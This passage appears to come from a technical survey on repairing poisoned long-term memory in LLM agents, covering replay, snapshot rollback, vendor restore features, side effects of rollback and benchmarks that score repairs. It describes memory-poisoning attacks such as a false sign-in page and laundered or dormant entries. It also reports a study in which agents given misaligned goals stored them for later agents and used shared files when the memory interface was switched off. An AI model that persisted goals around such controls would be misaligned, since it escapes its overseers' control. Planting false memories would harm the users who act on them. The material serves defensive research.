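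Repair works better for poisoning than those totals suggest. Most of the returning failures came from outdated memories, where 78.1% of the corrected cases failed again. The published rates imply that about 9% of corrected cases failed again across the other three kinds of fault combined. A case also counts as a returning failure if the answer lacks an expected fact, so the repair may have removed outdated values without storing the new ones.

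The benchmark hardly tested the repair of derived memories, which matters most when poison has spread. Of 143 memories derived from affected material, the system classified 141 as independently supported and quarantined none. The system's test for support is also lenient, since one unaffected source is enough even if it supports only part of the content. By this rule, the merged Wi-Fi summary would stay in use with its false address, because half of it came from the user.

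Dropping the support test might be the better choice after an attack, because losing a few harmless memories is less damaging than keeping a false sign-in page in memory. Without the test, the system corrected 88.0% of answers and kept 98.6% of harmless memories, but made about 14% more model calls.

A second test used 50 cases adapted from an outside benchmark, most involving several poisoned memories. The method corrected 68.0% of answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. The failure returned in 5.9% of the answers it corrected.

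Some repair methods don't start from a lineage graph. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), for instance, describes weakly probing an agent's memory to expose poisoned entries and make the agent forget them selectively. Munirathinam found that a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true note survived every automatic repair that tried to keep the note's useful content, so a person has to edit such notes.

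### Going back to a saved version

Rollback needs only a saved copy of the memory from before the poisoning, not a lineage graph. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on Google's open-source Agent Development Kit, that saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. After a rollback, the agent can read only the restored version. The operator can select a version by its number or describe it in ordinary language, for example by asking to go back to before a certain trip came up.

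Choosing a version by its description proved unreliable. ChronoMem searches short summaries of each change by keyword and by meaning, then has another model rank the results. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, it selected the right version 20.5% of the time and had it among its top five 38.9% of the time. For a second benchmark, the figure is 33.4% in the paper's table but 39.4% in its text.

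ChronoMem discards all later versions after a rollback, so an operator who goes back too far loses good memories. Rolling back too little leaves the bad entry in place. The operator should first export a copy of the current memory, which is also evidence of the attack, and then select the version by number, using the time at which the agent wrote the bad entry.

Restoring a snapshot still works much better than asking the agent to ignore what it has learned since. With Llama-3.1-8B on LoCoMo, answers after a ChronoMem rollback scored 36.1% for overlap with the reference answers, even with the errors in choosing a version. When the researchers left the memory unchanged and only told the model to answer as of the earlier date, the score was 2.3%. Telling an assistant to forget everything from last week may therefore give very little protection if the entries remain in memory.

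A legitimate rollback looks just like a replay attack, in which someone restores old memory to bring back a withdrawn approval. With a defence such as ElephantAgent, the agent will not run on the restored memory until the operator approves it as a new state.

### What current products let people restore

Most restore features in current products work on one memory at a time. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a managed store called Memory Bank, which saves a new read-only revision whenever a memory changes. If a model made the change, the revision also records what the model extracted from the source before merging it with the existing memory. Developers can label revisions with the source's identifier, filter by that label and return a memory to an earlier revision with one command. But if a bad page reached five memories, the developer has to roll back each one separately, and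 the labels exist only if the developer added them beforehand.

Google keeps revisions for 365 days by default, but for only 48 hours after the memory itself is deleted. This could be a problem after an attack, because Memory Bank automatically deletes a memory when new information appears to invalidate it. If a false claim displaces a true one and nobody notices within 48 hours, the true memory can no longer be recovered from its revisions. Operators who rely on revisions should export their memories regularly.

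Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that developers on its platform can roll back an agent's memory to an earlier version. Anthropic's reference page *Memory Versions* lists commands to view and redact versions, but none to restore one. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, developers have to fetch the old version and write its content back themselves. The site also says that versions survive the deletion of a memory and last for 30 days, with recent ones kept longer. Redaction removes content from the history, so it's worth saving a copy of a poisoned entry before redacting it.

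A developer also can't detach a memory store from a running session, according to i-SCOOP. The operator has to end the session to cut an agent off from a suspect store.

ChatGPT users have fewer options. Some plans have a version history for saved memories, but OpenAI mentions no equivalent for the newer, continually updated summary. Users can correct or delete parts of the summary. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but leaves the original source in place. If someone turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain, so users should also delete any poisoned chat.

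Some features with similar names don't restore long-term memory. As Su and colleagues point out, the rewind function in Google's development kit returns one session to an earlier point but doesn't change data stored for the user or the application. OpenAI's kit for building agents similarly lets developers remove recent items from a session's history. Either feature could undo a bad exchange in the current conversation, but not a note the agent saved last month.

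OpenClaw and Hermes keep their main memory in text files, so ordinary backup or version-control software can restore it. The operator should restore a version from before the bad write and then start a new session.

### Emails, payments and leaked data

These repairs change only the agent's own records. If the agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger, replay can produce a clean memory that would not have led it to send the email, but the stranger still has the list. The employee who typed a password into the false page still has to change it, and the operator still has to call the bank about a payment to the wrong account. Uyar treats past outputs and outside effects as out of scope, and Wang and colleagues limit rollback to the memory and records the agent maintains.

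A careless repair can add to the harm. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent restored to an old state may repeat an action that has already taken effect, or regain an authority that should have lapsed. Suppose the agent paid a supplier on Tuesday and the operator restores Monday's memory. With no record of the payment, the agent may pay again. If Monday's memory also contains an approval that the company withdrew on Wednesday, the agent may act on that too.

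The remedy Ding and colleagues report is to record irreversible actions separately and check that record before a restore. During a replay, the harness can then return the recorded result of Tuesday's payment instead of sending the money again. Wang and colleagues allow a replay to repeat an outside action only if the tool can be reset, repeating the action has no further effect, or another action, such as cancelling a booking, can compensate for it.

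The operator can use the same record to work out whom to contact. It should cover everything the agent sent, paid, shared or changed after saving the bad entry, not just the action that someone noticed. It has to be stored where neither the agent nor a rollback can change it, because restoring the memory to Monday's version removes anything the agent saved about Tuesday.

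## Judging whether a repaired memory can be trusted

A repaired memory can look clean and still hold a reworded copy of the false Wi-Fi policy. Before the agent acts on that memory again, the operator needs a reason to trust the repair. That reason could be a proof that the bad source no longer affects anything in memory, or tests for anything the repair missed. The only available proof depends on conditions that probably no deployed product fully meets, and a large share of repairs fail in tests.

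### What a certified replay would have to prove

A certified replay would prove that nothing in the bad source can affect what the agent now has stored, whatever anyone asks later. SMSR's certificate instead limits the chance of a false answer to one question while the bad entry is still in memory.

Let *r* be the content of the bad source, *x* everything else the agent received, and *M*′ the memory after the repair. The repaired memory is independent of the bad source if, for any two contents *r*₁ and *r*₂:

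*M*′(*r*₁, *x*) = *M*′(*r*₂, *x*)

If the Wi-Fi page had given a different address or explained how to unjam a printer, the repaired memory would be word for word the same.

Uyar states a proposition of this kind for selective replay. The repaired memory is independent of the revoked sources if four conditions hold:

1. Anything that influences a later session does so through stored objects that the system records.
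2. The provenance of those objects is complete.
3. The operator has marked every bad source as suspicious, perhaps along with some harmless ones.
4. Replay is deterministic, so running a write again on the same inputs gives the same result.

In the proof, every route from a bad source to future memory runs through recorded objects, and the system has a record of all the links between them. Revoking everything that descends from the marked sources therefore cuts every route. Replay then rebuilds the entries from clean inputs. The first rebuilt entry depends only on clean material, and so does each later entry in the log. Since the same inputs always give the same result, the finished memory also depends only on clean material.

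The argument seems largely right, but one part is too optimistic. Uyar writes that hidden model state, incomplete provenance and unsafe replays all make the system fall back to a full rollback. The system can detect an unsafe replay from its own records, but a provenance link missing from those records can't trigger the rollback.

Independence also doesn't guarantee quality. An empty memory is independent of every source, and a repaired one may still contain false claims from a source that nobody marked. A useful certificate would need to include evidence of what the repair kept.

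### Influence that leaves no record

Uyar's agent couldn't change files, so it could leave only memory entries and summaries for a later session. Most deployed agents can also edit documents, calendars and code. Suppose one of these agents copies the false sign-in address into a shared onboarding guide and reads the guide a month later. The guide's text is logged as a new tool result with no parents, so the repair misses it.

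*A Survey on the Security of Long-Term Memory in LLM Agents* (Lin, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a study in which Debeshee Das and colleagues gave agents misaligned goals in their system prompts. The agents could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory interface, some agents used shared files instead. A harness can track some of this sharing by labelling every file the agent writes, so that a later read has a parent in the lineage graph.

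People can also carry poisoned content back into the agent's memory. An employee who has read the agent's bad advice may later tell the agent to remember that staff sign in at that address. The new entry comes from a trusted user and has no recorded link to the web page. The harness's logs would not show the connection, so the operator has to review what users said after they received the bad advice.

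Missing memories are a harder case. A false claim can lead an agent to delete a true entry, or to decide that a correct warning isn't worth saving. Neither leaves a bad entry to revoke, and replay repeats only the writes that took place. To cover these cases, the harness would have to log deletions and decisions not to save, and replay those as well.

Uyar also excludes hidden model state and the chat buffers that agent frameworks manage themselves. Ending all running sessions clears most of these buffers. But if a provider has trained a model on the poisoned conversations, repairing the memory store will not help.

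### The price of complete provenance

Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra in a November 2026 revision of their survey. It takes the cautious approach to lineage, counting everything the model could read during a write as a parent of the new entry. It also uses encryption, so that deleting a source makes the protected contents of all its recorded descendants unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and its current keys.

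How much this destroys depends on how much text the model reads for each write. In tests on ten long conversations, LinEra deleted 1% of the turns when the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories.

| What the model read for each write | Derived memories lost | Answer score before deletion | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

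(The score measures overlap with the reference answers, before the system rebuilt anything.)

The number of turns each memory depends on explains most of the difference. If a memory depends on *n* turns and each turn has a 1% chance of deletion, the memory is lost with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For four turns that is 3.9%, almost exactly the measured figure, while a loss of 73% corresponds to about 130 turns. The short windows also gave better answers before any deletion, at least with this model, so an operator may lose little by using them.

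A restricted write operation takes the same idea further by making a separate model call for each write, in which the harness supplies only the entries it lists as parents. The record of parents is then complete for that write, because the model can't use text it never received. MemLineage's estimates of each parent's influence can't guarantee this, and wrongly ignoring a single parent invalidates the proof.

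Even then, something outside the short window may have prompted the agent to write. The harness would need to record what triggered each write as well as what went into it.

### Marking every bad source

Uyar's system was told from the start which source was bad, but a real investigation may find one hostile page and miss two others. If it has an independent 90% chance of finding each of three bad sources, it will find all three only 73% of the time.

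The proposition still holds if the operator marks too many sources, but not if they mark too few. After a serious incident, it therefore makes sense to mark whole groups, such as everything from the same web domain or sender, or all outside material the agent read since a certain date. If an ordinary user planted false records by asking questions, as in MINJA, the group would be all of that user's sessions. The operator loses some useful memories this way, but can restore the harmless ones after checking them.

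A certificate could also make this limit clear by naming the sources it covers, as in "independent of these 14 web pages". Someone can check that claim, whereas checking "free of poison" would require a complete list of the poison, which nobody has.

### Running the same write twice

A replayed write, like a replayed incident, can come out differently because models choose their words partly at random and providers change the systems behind them. Uyar's main experiments avoided this by using fixed rules instead of a language model. In the live trials, switching to a larger local model with 32 billion parameters didn't improve the trade-off between safety, retained memory and cost.

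There are three partial remedies:

- **Stored outputs.** If none of a write's inputs have changed, the harness can reuse the output it saved at the time. It can't do this for an affected write, because the bad source helped to shape the old output.
- **Pinned versions.** An operator who runs a downloaded model can keep the exact weights and settings. A hosted model stays available only as long as its provider keeps serving it, and differences in hardware can still change a word here and there.
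- **Writes by ordinary code.** A program that copies a date or a phone number into a fixed field gives the same result every time, but it can't write a summary.

Strict determinism is probably more than independence needs, however. Suppose the model picks its words at random but receives only clean inputs. Every possible memory then has the same probability whatever the bad source contained:

P(*M*′ | *r*₁, *x*) = P(*M*′ | *r*₂, *x*)

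Of Uyar's four conditions, determinism should worry an operator least. Two replays may produce different memories, but the bad source doesn't influence which one the agent gets, unless someone runs several replays and keeps the one closest to the old, poisoned memory. Determinism matters more for auditing, because it lets an outsider repeat the replay and get an identical memory. Without it, an auditor with stored outputs can at least confirm that each model call received only clean inputs.

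### No system certifies a replay yet

No published system appears to provide certified replay for an agent that runs on a language model. Uyar's proposition assumes that the conditions hold, and Uyar acknowledges that partial provenance would weaken or break the claim.

Three later systems come close in different ways. Lin and colleagues describe work by Yao and colleagues on execution-state unlearning, which restores a clean early part of a run and replays the rest without the unwanted material. It also covers active summaries, plans and cached state, which repairing stored entries alone does not. But it assumes that the run can be replayed with deterministic steps or fixed randomness, which is hard to do with a hosted model.

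LinEra offers a cryptographic guarantee about deletion, but only for descendants it has recorded. The "certified repair" in the title of MemGov's paper concerns conflicts between memories. MemGov checks a limited group of memories against supplied rules and returns either a compatible set or a record of the conflict.

### Scoring a repair

Until someone builds a certified replay, operators have to rely on tests. A good test has to penalise a repair that leaves poison behind as well as one that destroys everything useful. Munirathinam designed PurgeBench with this in mind. It plants 30 poisoned entries in a memory store, runs a repair and combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

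score = [2 × *E* × *U* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*

Here *E* (eradication) is how much of the poison the repair removed, *U* is how much useful memory it kept, and *R* is how well the poison stayed away afterwards. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which stays close to the lower of the two.

Suppose a repair removes 24 of the 30 entries (*E* = 0.8), keeps 90% of the useful memory (*U* = 0.9) and has a resistance of 0.9. The harmonic mean is 1.44 / 1.7, or about 0.85, and the final score is about 0.76. Wiping the whole memory gives *E* = 1 and *U* = 0, so it scores zero, as does doing nothing. With an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, a complete wipe could score 0.5.

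Munirathinam tested seven repair procedures. The best, purging every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64 and removed four of the five classes of poison: direct, laundered, dormant and procedural. If the classes are equal in size, it eradicated 80% of the poison, and a repair with no other fault would have scored 0.89. So purging by source must also have lost some useful memories or let some poison return.

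The detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036 when Munirathinam used them for repair. A procedure that removed one entry out of 30, lost nothing useful and let nothing return would have scored about 0.065. The same guard did well on its own project's benchmark, so the result depends heavily on the kind of poison. PurgeBench uses plausible false statements, which the detectors don't check for.

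The class that survived was mixed entries, which here were otherwise legitimate notes from a trusted source that contained harmful instructions. No method that preserved the rest of the memory removed any of them, so Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines such notes for a person to review. A future version might try to remove only the harmful words.

Munirathinam also created memorywire, the memory format whose source field the winning procedure uses. The paper acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation on a self-built benchmark, and the test code is public so that others can repeat the test. The advantage over the detectors is large enough that an independent test would probably find it too. The 0.64 figure is less certain to hold in real products, because purging by source removes a laundered entry only if the entry is still labeled untrusted, and many agents would have saved it under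 their own name.

By default, the recovery tool also marks purged entries as deleted instead of erasing them. This makes mistakes easy to undo, but the poison is still in the database, and the repair depends on every search skipping the marked entries. Shen and colleagues found that several memory systems don't reliably skip them.

### Judging the store, not the agent's report

An agent that says it has deleted a memory may have deleted the wrong one, or only one of several copies. *MemSecBench* therefore ignores the agent's account of a repair. A judge model compares the stored memory before and after the repair, and a call to a delete tool doesn't count as evidence of success.

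The benchmark has 310 cases drawn from coding and science, daily life and office work. In each case, the agent works on an ordinary task and may save a harmful entry to its memory. If it does, the benchmark makes two copies of the memory. The agent uses one copy in a later task where the entry could cause harm. With the other copy, the agent gets a general request to repair its memory that doesn't identify the harmful entry.

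The researchers ran all the cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful memory in 86.3% of the poisoned cases but kept every required harmless memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In another 30.2%, they removed or neutralised the harmful memory but lost at least one required harmless memory, so an operator who checked only for the poison would have counted these cases as successes.

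The table shows the share of poisoned cases in which the repair fully succeeded. "Native" is the agent's own file-based memory, Mem0-Graph is mem0 with added links between related names and topics, and A-MEM stores memories as linked notes.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
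| Native | 46% | 70% | 88% | 37% | 47% | 51% |
| mem0 | 35% | 65% | 86% | 32% | 60% | 62% |
| Mem0-Graph | 39% | 56% | 87% | 32% | 55% | 35% |
| A-MEM | 88% | 89% | 93% | 21% | 49% | 24% |

A-MEM had the best repair rate with every model on OpenClaw and the worst with two of the three on Hermes. The memory system alone doesn't determine the repair rate, so an operator has to test the agent, model and memory system together, and test again after changing any of them. Resistance to attack doesn't predict repair either. With DeepSeek on OpenClaw, replacing the native memory with A-MEM barely changed the end-to-end attack success rate (59.0% against 56.5%) but raised the rate of successful repairs from 46% to 88%.

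Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers ran each case only once per combination and the judge model sometimes disagreed with human annotators. It matched one annotator on 90.6% of 500 sampled verdicts and another on 91.8%. The standard is strict, since losing a single required memory counts as failure. An operator who knows which source is bad and has its lineage would probably do better than an agent that has to find the problem from a general request.

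The benchmark also checks the repaired store without giving the agent the harmful task again. Gao and colleagues tested that step in MemPoison by deleting the planted poison from the store, repeating the search and having the model respond again. Over 90% of the poisoned responses became clean at all three levels of difficulty. This is encouraging, but they knew exactly what to delete, and a failure rate of even a few per cent would be too high for an agent that makes payments.

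### Looking for what a deletion left behind

Existing memory systems give operators little help with such checks. In the April 2026 version of their survey, Lin and colleagues found that verification after deletion was a gap in every system they examined. No published design had all nine of the controls they considered necessary. Only about 5% of the roughly 70 works they collected dealt mainly with forgetting or rollback.

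Researchers have since built several tests for leftovers. They mostly concern private facts that a user wants removed, but a false sign-in address can survive in the same places. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that deleting the raw entries was not enough, but that every method that also acted on the memories derived from them eliminated the worst of the leftovers.

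*MemCut* (2026) uses 456 hand-designed secrets, each with a marked trail of evidence through the agent's memory. After a deletion, it first measures whether ordinary retrieval still brings up the secret. It then measures whether a model can work out the secret when given all the surviving entries that trace back to it. A repair can pass the first test and fail the second because the search ranked the surviving entries too low to return them, though a differently worded question might still retrieve them.

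Across five memory designs and four models, a major weakness of MemCut's basic deletion methods was that they considered too few entries for deletion. An operator should therefore search the whole store, including summaries, skills and session logs, for the false address and reworded versions of the claim, instead of only asking the agent a few questions.

Comparing the repaired agent with one that was never exposed to the poison makes the results easier to interpret. *AfterDeleteBench*, which Lin and colleagues describe in their revised survey, compares a memory that held a piece of information and then lost it with one that never held it. If both agents recommend the same false address, the model may have invented it or found it elsewhere. If only the repaired agent recommends it, the repair has failed. The difference between the two agents is also a practical test of the independence in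 Uyar's proposition. A small difference isn't enough to show that the repaired memory can be trusted, since both agents could be giving bad advice.

The operator should keep checking after the repair, because a surviving fragment can spread. Comparing snapshots of the memory, as Yang and colleagues do to separate persistence from propagation, would show whether a repaired memory is becoming contaminated again, but not why. The Wi-Fi page may still be online, and an agent that reads it again can save the false policy again even after a perfect repair. Testing once with the page blocked helps the operator tell whether the contamination comes from a surviving fragment or from the page.

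The revised survey defines a correct rollback as one that restores the old memory with all later deletions and withdrawn permissions still applied. After restoring a backup, the operator should also check this, for example by asking the agent to use an approval that the company withdrew after the backup was made.

### How many clean tests are enough

Lin and colleagues also give a formal standard for verified forgetting. For each piece of deleted content *X*, testers choose a set of questions *Q* and a limit ε before they begin. The deletion passes if:

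P(a question from *Q* exposes *X*) ≤ ε

Passing a few tests doesn't show that the agent's failure rate is low. If it passes all *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even a 1% failure rate gives a 63% chance of at least one bad answer over 100 relevant requests. Any limit that a test places on the failure rate also applies only to requests like those tested. If a dormant bad memory takes effect when someone mentions a particular supplier, the agent can still answer 300 questions about the office network correctly.

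A successful test therefore gives the operator a limit per request, similar to SMSR's bound, but not the independence that a certified replay would provide. A few hundred clean tests may be enough for an agent that only answers questions. If the agent can send money or confidential files, it would be sensible to keep requiring a person's approval for those actions for some time after the repair, and to rebuild from a backup older than the attack if any test fails.
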